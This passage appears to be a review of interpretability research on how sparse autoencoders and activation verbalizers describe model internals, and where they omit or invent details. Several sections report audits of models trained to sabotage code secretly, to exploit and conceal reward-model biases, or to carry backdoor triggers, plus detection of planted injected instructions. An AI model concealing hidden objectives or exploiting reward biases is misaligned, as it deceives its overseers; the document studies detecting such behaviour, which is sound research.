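The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of information when a shared channel with limited capacity broadcasts it to many processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* but questioned the figure of 25 active concepts, because people can hold only about three or four items in working memory. They suspected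 that many of the 25 tokens were facets of the same idea.

Further experiments by the Anthropic researchers support this suspicion. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts from all the middle layers together contained only about six of the words it had read at any point, and a single layer's readout contained one or two. When the list contained only animals, the readouts soon included nearly all 80 animals on it, even those the model had not reached yet. Finding "whale" in a readout therefore doesn't show that the text mentioned whales, because the model may be representing animals in general.

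Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether content enters the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts for consciousness. To test this, the researchers gave the model blends of two country names, such as a vector partway between two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way up the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other, so a single word describes it better than it would describe an even mixture. The graded beliefs in the experiments with random numbers behaved differently, so this result may not extend beyond choices between distinct concepts.

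Anthropic published three reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long argue that the J-space can only approximate any real workspace in the model. A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog". The model might also have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The lens would then count one concept several times and miss others.

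Butlin and the other three reviewers also question the evidence that many parts of the model read from the J-space. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified token directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. But the lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too, even if each direction works through a different mechanism. The Anthropic researchers also had other evidence, including a small set of attention heads that preferentially carry token directions between positions, which the reviewers found suggestive but inconclusive. In the early middle layers, some sparse autoencoder features were amplified even more strongly than token directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

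The third reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reported the results in the *External commentary*. The tests on multilingual prompts and typos worked, but on two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and the directions for pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but expects the lens to miss some of that memory's contents and to produce false positives.

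The replication also found content that has a single token in Chinese but not in English. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared in the readouts for ambiguous text such as crossword clues, wordplay and lines of poetry. In one example, Qwen normally pointed out the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but it listed the health benefits of eggs after the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens' directions. Nanda calls the results preliminary, since a push of this kind can also disrupt the model. If they hold up, an English-only vocabulary would have hidden a step in Qwen's processing.

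### Feature labels as a second vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, so it isn't restricted to tokens. Most of these directions lie outside the J-space. The Anthropic researchers measured how sharply each feature's direction singles out a few tokens, excluding features that mainly produce the next token. Even in the layer with the highest share, only about 15% of all features in the dictionary passed the threshold.

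Many of the others are easy to describe. One responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Both can be named with a phrase, though not with a single token. However, describing activations with this vocabulary also loses information.

An autoencoder's features leave part of an activation unexplained, and that part has no label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

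Removing that remainder makes the model's predictions worse. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger autoencoders may not fix this, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that they mostly do poorly on the same contexts as small ones.

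More is lost when a feature is labelled. A labelling model that reads only the passages where a feature is most active may write "the Golden Gate Bridge" for a feature that also responds weakly to other bridges or to San Francisco. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recommends showing the labelling model weaker examples too, which produces labels that fit more of the feature's activity but are less specific.

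A feature's label can also cover texts that don't activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which language models wrote new texts similar to those that had activated a feature. Many features that seemed to have a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new texts, and on average these failures were more common in larger autoencoders. A larger autoencoder can therefore explain more of the activation while its labels predict less reliably when its features are active.

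Researchers turned to features partly because individual neurons seemed hard to label. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and predict the neuron's activity from the label. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if we treat their positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

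If this holds for other models, neurons would have an advantage over sparse autoencoder features, because a layer's neurons account for what its second step adds to the residual stream with no unexplained remainder. But attention also adds to the residual stream, and a large model has too many neurons to list in a paragraph. A neuron with one main function may also have minor ones that its label leaves out.

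### Concepts without a word

When no existing word fits, people can coin one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose doing this for concepts that models have and people lack, and for human concepts that models misunderstand. Each new word gets its own input vector, which is the only part of the model that training changes. They demonstrate the method with one word that controls the length of responses and another that makes them more varied.

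Both of these are human concepts, so the demonstration shows that people can teach a model a new word but not that they can learn one from it. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), began to address this by asking models to explain their new words in ordinary English. To check an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which affect the model's behaviour in a similar way but look unrelated to people. A description can therefore pass a test on a model and still give a human reader the wrong idea.

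Sometimes the words exist but the model can't produce them. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which may be an ordinary phrase. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have backdoors, then asked the models about them without including the trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. One likely reason is that the trigger always comes before the behaviour in the training examples.

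Hidden behaviour can show up as words in a model's activations. When Anthropic tested a model whose training had led it to sabotage code, the J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests. A phrase that triggers hidden behaviour may be harder to find this way. The model's weights store the link between the phrase and the behaviour, and an activation from a prompt without the phrase may contain no trace of it for a verbalizer to describe.

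## Where information is lost between the activation and the reader

Suppose a description of the activation at "Jos" leaves out Yi Jang-gon, the war minister who prevented the executions. The omission has four possible causes, each with its own test.

| Why the fact doesn't reach the reader | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|
| The activation doesn't hold it at this layer and token | A new probe for the fact fails here, though it may succeed at another layer or token |
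| The activation holds it, but the verbalizer can't read it | The probe succeeds, but the verbalizer gets the fact wrong even in answer to a direct question |
| The verbalizer can read it but leaves it out | The fact appears after a direct question, a longer word limit or a reward for mentioning it |
| The description conveys it in words that mean something else to people | The words state something false, but changing them makes the reconstruction worse, and only if the reconstructor trained with this verbalizer |

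Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that no fact about a prompt is strictly absent from an activation, so saying that an activation "doesn't hold" a fact here means that a probe can't find it. The probe also has to be trained on the current version of the model. When Dingeto kept training a small model, existing probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still there and a simple correction restored their accuracy.

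Direct questions cause a different problem because they contain clues. A verbalizer that recognises the 1519 purge might name Yi Jang-gon from its own knowledge of Korean history. It's safer to test it on pairs of texts that differ only in the fact being tested. An NLA also runs on a fixed prompt, so researchers have to fine-tune it before it can answer questions, and the fine-tuning may teach it to read more from the activation.

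### The wrong layer or token

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

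Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. Descriptions from NLAs trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor using only the later layer could have found the model's bias toward chocolate but not the reason for it.

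Earlier work found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none in later layers, which suggests that the later activations lacked the concept. But features can miss content that a probe would find, so the later verbalizers may also have left out some information that was in the activations.

In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12. Their standard NLA described the concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on, so the activations at the earlier layers probably carried a clearer signal.

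Sometimes a method fails at a particular layer even though the activations contain the information. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on activations from six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. All of them did poorly on early layers. At the final layer, activation oracles got worse again but LatentQA did not. Both methods used the same activations, so missing information can't explain the oracles' drop. The best layer also depended on the text. Emotional tone was easy to recover by the middle layers, while news and scientific text benefited from later ones.

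The choice of token matters at least as much. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the public NLAs for four open models to describe every token in four sets of transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions. A judge model then decided whether each description was about the threat under investigation, such as an instruction an attacker had planted in the input. In three of the four sets, only 1% to 30% of the descriptions were about the threat. Tokens inside a planted instruction produced a relevant description 13 to 66 times as often as tokens outside it.

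Describing a well-chosen 5% of the tokens worked almost as well on three datasets as describing all of them. The layout of the chat, such as who was speaking, was usually a better guide to which tokens to choose than anything computed from the activations. So if a description of one arbitrary token doesn't mention a threat, that is very weak evidence about the rest of the transcript.

### A claim-by-claim audit

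Even at a good layer and token, an activation may hold little of a text's detail. Dingeto investigated this with the public NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The test took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of web text. For each one, a language model changed that claim and nothing else in the description. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions:

Δ = score(original description) − score(description with one claim changed)

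Dingeto calls a claim grounded if Δ is above a threshold. About 2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and about 4% at 0.02. The original descriptions had an average score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, so almost none of that score depended on any single specific claim.

This works only if the edits are small. One editing model that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large.

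Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control, using the score to pick out a topic known to be in the activation worked only 28% of the time. A true claim can also fail the test if the fact accounts for very little of the activation's variance. Because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, the 2% doesn't measure how many claims are true.

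Dingeto's comparison avoids the reconstructor by using probes. After a correction for lucky guesses, the probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. Averaging the activations over the text raised the figure for gist to about 50%. The result for specific facts was the same at every layer from 16 to 27.

Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activation, which seems right for content a linear probe could find. But Rep2Text, which uses a trained network instead, recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages from one activation, so activations may contain some detail that linear probes miss, at least for short texts.

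Reading a later layer would help a little. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token and used the logit lens to look for that token. The token was among the top 50 candidates for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads, and for 10% near the end of the model.

### Present but unread

Researchers can use models with a secret word to check whether a verbalizer misses content that an activation holds. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Linear probes on the same kind of activation could still tell five secret-word models apart, even on off-topic text. An oracle answers a direct question, so a lack of space can't explain its failure. However, the probes only had to distinguish the five models, so they could have used any trace of the models' separate fine-tuning rather than the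 secret words.

Chalnev compared probes with text descriptions more directly in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. For six yes/no tasks, a linear probe classified the activation at a text's last token, and GPT-5 answered the same questions from the verbalizer's description of that activation.

| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
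| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes outperformed the descriptions every time, including when Chalnev averaged over all the tokens in a text. Descriptions came closest on topic and tense. The comparison favours the probes because each one was trained on labelled examples of a single question, while one description of at most 128 tokens had to cover any question. The gaps therefore include both facts the verbalizer couldn't read from the activation and facts it left out of the description.

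For language, the descriptions scored 50.7%, no better than chance. Chalnev had trained the verbalizer only on English text, and adding other languages to its training raised the score to 78.5%. The target model was the same, so its activations already contained information about the language that the first verbalizer had not learned to decode or describe.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation at the final space. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe identified the first digit every time. The descriptions contained that digit 52% of the time and never gave the full answer. Some of the correct digits were probably luck, because the verbalizer tended to produce numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the problem.

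With real text, nobody knows exactly what information an activation should contain. Dingeto therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stories, each made by filling five slots in a template. In one set of stories, the name, place and object come before the point where Dingeto takes the activation, and the activity and ending come after it. The activation can't encode the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't read them yet and Dingeto chose them at random.

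In a second set of stories, about a marketplace, probes recovered some facts 55% to 72% of the time. An NLA trained on the same activations stated those facts correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. It gave a value for every slot, so a lack of space can't explain the difference. Dingeto calls this a readout gap, as opposed to a storage gap, where the activation lacks the fact.

### Read but left out

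A verbalizer may also leave out information in the activation because it has learned to mention other things. One can test this by changing the reward while keeping the activations the same, as Zhao and colleagues did with a method called AVPO.

AVPO turns a text's last activation into an approximation of the text. A separate model then answers questions using only that approximation, so a person can check where each answer came from. The texts were at most 64 tokens long and included encyclopedia entries, news, scientific writing and requests to chatbots. Each came with one question about its gist and one about a detail.

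The verbalizer first learned to reproduce the text, with every token counting equally. In preference training, it then generated eight versions of each text. Zhao and colleagues gave each version a single score that combined how well it supported the answers to the two questions and how many names and numbers it matched. They then trained the verbalizer to make the best version more likely relative to the worst, and repeated this for several rounds.

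These are the scores for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means that every answer was fully correct:

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| UAV, an earlier method with a trained adapter | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AVPO after one round | 0.48 | 0.54 |
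| AVPO after four rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 |

In another version, the much smaller Qwen3-4B read Llama's activations. Preference training raised its scores from 0.35 to 0.63 for gist and from 0.43 to 0.62 for detail. The activations had not changed, so they must already have held the additional information. Preference training could have improved both what the verbalizer extracts from the activations and what it includes in its descriptions, and the scores don't separate the two. But after four rounds of preference training, 28% of the Llama verbalizer's outputs were highly repetitive, up from 0.6%.

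Nearly every method scores higher on detail than on gist, which is surprising because Dingeto found the opposite. But the two scores aren't comparable, because a gist answer has to cover the whole text, while a detail question can reveal much of its own answer. For example, the detail question for a request to write a quiz with Likert scales was "What type of questions should the quiz include?" Some detail questions were also about tone or intent rather than names and numbers.

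A test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes separated the kinds of detail. No method gave the patient's correct name more than 9% of the time, although the best ones scored about 0.5 for the main complaint. The test also caught AVPO dropping facts it had previously reported:

| | Before preference training | After four rounds | With no information about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sex | 96% | 70% | 70% |
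| Age within two years | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Score for the main complaint | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Before training, the verbalizer could report the patient's sex from the activations. The rewards rarely depended on age or sex, and after training, the verbalizer's answers about sex were no better than chance, even though the activations still contained that information.

Rewarding accuracy can also cause omissions. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them, but mainly because they became vaguer. One source text was an announcement of an event run by a Korean language programme. The standard NLA's description mentioned two universities that were not in the visible passage. The description from the penalised version began with an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".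 Bazzani and Mossing then limited this kind of reward to a short phase at the end of training, which made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

A second verbalizer can reveal some omissions without retraining. Denamganaï gave the same activations to an NLA and an activation oracle with one general request, and found that their texts shared only a minority of their concepts. If only one text contains a fact about the input that nobody could have guessed, then the activation held that fact and the other verbalizer left it out.

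### Words that only the reconstructor understands

Some information reaches the description but not the reader. In one of Dingeto's artificial stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's description of the activation, Mia is at the market with a mirror, then paints, and then finds a shell.

Only the name, "Mia", is right, but the reconstruction was nearly perfect. Changing the name hardly affected the reconstruction, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" made it clearly worse, so the reconstructor was relying on three false words. "Paint" is in the slot for the activity, which the activation can't encode, so the word must have carried other information about the activation.

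Dingeto calls this a private code. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never processed this verbalizer's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded slots that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the independent reconstructor were simply worse.

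It isn't clear how common private codes are in larger NLAs. On the public Qwen NLA, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing the descriptions preserved most of the score, and similar tests on the Claude NLAs found little sign of a code. But those tests change the whole description at once, so they could miss a code in a few of its words. They would also miss a code based on meaning, since a paraphrase of "at the market" is still about a market.

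*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a related experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers warm-started an NLA on statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of this NLA's claims were implausible, yet its reconstructions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA with a normal warm start. The researchers suggest that the false statements may vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, which would amount to a code.

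A simpler explanation is that correct information about the final token could account for nearly all of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last words correctly, even when told to make everything false, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the final token reached 67%.

Even when a description contains no hidden code, ordinary ambiguity can mislead a reader. For example, "the model is confident" has two possible meanings. An independent reconstructor wouldn't detect this ambiguity. A better test is to have people use the description to predict something specific, such as whether the model's answer is correct.

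### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto first tried to solve these problems by changing the NLA's training. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims increased the reward, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Dingeto also trained the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions, but this erased details that even new probes couldn't recover from the activations.

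Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the target model in a different way. During training, small linear predictors read a middle layer and try to recover facts that the researchers have chosen in advance. The model trains on both tasks together:

total loss = next-token loss + w × loss of the added predictors

The number w sets how much the readable facts matter compared with predicting text. The model can lower the second term only by keeping those facts in a form that a linear predictor can recover.

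On the artificial stories, new probes then recovered the chosen facts every time. New NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The next-token loss rose by a negligible 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits).

Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common content words appeared in the text. New probes ranked texts with a given word above texts without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for a model without RECAP. The loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which is within chance variation. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a substantial increase for a language model.

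The verbalizer improved much less than the probes. In the first test, 44% of the words it reported were in the text, up from 6% without RECAP. This figure ranged from 44% to 63% depending on the training run and the reconstructor. A probe that found the same share of the text's words was right about 80% of the time. Larger models, more input tokens and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe. At least in this experiment, most of the remaining loss happened when the verbalizer turned the activation into text.

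Dingeto therefore suggests using the probes to check the verbalizer. A probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% of the time without it. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe for the RECAP model still ranked the true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

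RECAP protects only the facts that researchers choose, but one of the main reasons to use a verbalizer is to find things nobody thought to look for. Probes for words outside the chosen 64 gained no advantage. RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the added predictors. Using the predictors on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Keeping a fact readable doesn't make the model use it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

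## Details that descriptions invent

Verbalizers usually fill in missing information with invented details. One description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation in the carrot couplet quotes the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", but the line in the prompt was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description also mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request to fix the poem, neither of which was in the prompt. The activation evidently conveyed what the line meant and what kind of text it came from, but not its exact wording. The verbalizer supplied new wording and added things that often accompany amateur verse.

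A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false or unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one in a description of a text about Korean historical records. According to the description, the text refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, but it never mentions them. A person who remembered only that an article was about Korean historical records could easily make the same mistake, since the annals are a famous example.

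### How a gist produces false specifics

The verbalizer learned its style in the warm start by imitating summaries that Claude wrote with the whole text available. The prompt for those summaries invited examples from the text and included the instruction "Be specific and precise". But the verbalizer had only a single activation to work from, which may hold the topic but few of the names and quotations. To imitate the summaries well, it had to write a name wherever Claude would have, even if the activation didn't determine which name. The prompt did allow words such as "often" and "typically", but Claude had no reason to be unsure about a text it could read.

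Reconstruction training does little to stop the verbalizer from inventing details. Suppose an activation encodes that a text is about a Joseon king, and it fits four kings equally well. If the verbalizer picks one of the four names at random, its choice carries no information about the activation. After training on many such descriptions, the reconstructor learns to treat each name as meaning "a Joseon king". It then rebuilds the activation equally well from a name or from the phrase "a Joseon king", so both descriptions earn the same reward, even though the name is wrong three times out of four.

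A false name can even increase the reward. Suppose the activation points slightly towards King Jungjong, whom the text doesn't mention. Naming him misdescribes the text, but it gives the reconstructor accurate information about the activation's direction, which improves the reconstruction.

Invented quotations seem to come largely from missing information. Descriptions from Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA matched the text for only about three tokens in a row on average, so a sentence-long quotation in one is probably mostly invented. The version given the activations from 12 consecutive tokens could quote much longer stretches accurately.

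### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to the model's pretraining data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description, sorted them by specificity and judged whether the text supported them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | About 64% |
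| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | About 28% |
| Specific detail | A supposed quotation from the text | About 24% |

Even claims about themes were false more than a third of the time. Most of the false claims were loosely related to the text, as the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is to Korean historical records. The descriptions also agreed well with sparse autoencoder features active on the same text, but those features tend to represent broad concepts, so the agreement supports a description's themes more than its names and quotations.

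The percentages are approximate because Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, and they cover only claims about the input text. A statement such as "the model suspects a test" is about the model itself, so it can't be checked against any text. Nobody has measured how accurate such statements are. They are often broad, so their accuracy might be closer to that of claims about themes than claims about details.

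Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense because the verbalizer samples each description separately from a different activation. Content that the model represents throughout a passage should keep appearing, while a random guess should change from one token to the next.

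A guess can also recur because the verbalizer tends to produce certain words or numbers whatever the input. Chalnev's verbalizer, for example, kept producing the same few numbers, and the word "book" appeared in descriptions for every Taboo model. An auditor should therefore check whether a repeated claim also appears in descriptions of unrelated texts.

Deleting a claim and rebuilding the activation gives a weaker signal of whether the claim is true. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if some of them convey which way an activation leans. But the results for individual transcripts were noisy, so the test is unreliable for any particular claim. In Dingeto's audit, which changed claims instead of deleting them, very few specific claims affected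 the reconstruction at all.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstruction score rose. Longer training might be expected to lower the rate if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the flat rate makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation. In open models, however, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common during training.

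### A warm start on false statements

One experiment tested how much the accuracy of the original summaries matters by warm-starting an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false statements. One source text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a form of Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the text traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that it listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as the required materials.

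The researchers trained a second NLA the same way but with normal summaries. They ran both on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge every claim against the text, with partial credit for partly correct claims.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
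| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the NLA with the false warm start reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal NLA, but almost all its claims were still implausible. The gap in plausibility narrowed, mostly because the normal NLA's claims became less accurate. Denamganaï takes these results as a sign that the reconstruction objective doesn't select against false claims, but points out that the experiment doesn't show how well a language model can judge plausibility.

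The high reconstruction score could come from correct claims about the final token, from regular patterns in Claude's false statements, or from both. The researchers compare such patterns to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's number preferences also picks up that model's favourite animal.

Reinforcement learning removed additions that had nothing to do with the text. In one version, the researchers ended every warm-start summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer first learned to repeat it every time, then dropped it within 100 training updates, about 12% of the run. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing the items in a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 updates, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did.

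Training probably removed the sentence about Carthage because it took up space without helping reconstruction. Descriptions in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. The sentence's absurdity played no part, and a false claim that varies with the text can survive the same training.

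These results come from one small and fairly old model. The researchers used 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 for the public version of this NLA, which reached an FVE of 0.75. Larger models may do much better. The least reliable kind of claim from the Opus 4.6 NLA was still true 24% of the time, although that NLA's FVE was only 0.61. The two studies used different judges and divided descriptions into claims differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to infer accuracy from FVE.

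### Whose knowledge a description expresses

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, so even a true claim in its description may not come from the activation. The activation might convey only the topic, and the verbalizer might add the fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions, with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B as the target models.

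Earlier papers tested such methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of the target model the same questions, giving it the original text but no activations. On Llama, the copy's average accuracy across six kinds of question was 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the copy averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61.

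They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations at all its tokens. An ordinary Llama that answered the same questions from the recovered text was about as accurate as the verbalizer. A good score on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, but not that the verbalizer extracts anything the target model has added to it.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented a set of people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't give the verbalizer this training. These are the results for country of origin on Llama:

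| Attributes in the biographies | Verbalizer, from activations | Ordinary model, from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled between the people | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented, as were the names | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer did well only when a name was a good clue to the answer. After the attributes were shuffled, someone with an Italian name might come from Japan. The verbalizer's answers then matched the attributes typical of the names better than the ones the target model had learned, so it apparently based its answers on the names.

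Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target model had not. The verbalizer gave the correct favourite food 45% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained the answer. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

This is strong evidence that verbalizers answer using facts from their own training, but it doesn't show that they fail to use facts the target model has learned. When both models had learned the invented facts, the verbalizer's accuracy averaged 0.24 across the six attributes. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged 0.25, so the activations may have held too little information from the biographies for either method to read. Li and colleagues also didn't test activation oracles or NLAs.

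It is even harder to tell whose knowledge an NLA's description expresses, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Denamganaï cites two studies on this. In *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026), Audrey Anurin found that public NLAs largely summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, but its performance dropped by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

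Anurin concludes that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Descriptions transfer between models, which fits this conclusion, because descriptions that depended on one model's peculiarities should be of little use to another. But two models that read the same text may also draw the same inferences from it, so a description that transfers could still contain more than a summary.

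In the other study, *WorkspaceBench* (2026), Camila Blank and colleagues tested whether descriptions reveal intermediate steps in Qwen3.6-27B. For example, the model completes "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe", and a good description should mention iron. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly more than 80% of the time without writing out its reasoning, and if the intermediate step appeared in neither the prompt nor the continuation.

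The NLA descriptions revealed much of this content, but nearly all also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues therefore put little confidence in claims that nobody can check. Even the correct answers are ambiguous, because a language model that read only the prompt also did well. Anyone who knows some chemistry can work out that element 26 is iron.

### Content that was not in the input

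Other descriptions have contained information that a summary of the input would be unlikely to include. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on five such conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for references to languages. References to the language of the answer appeared well before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

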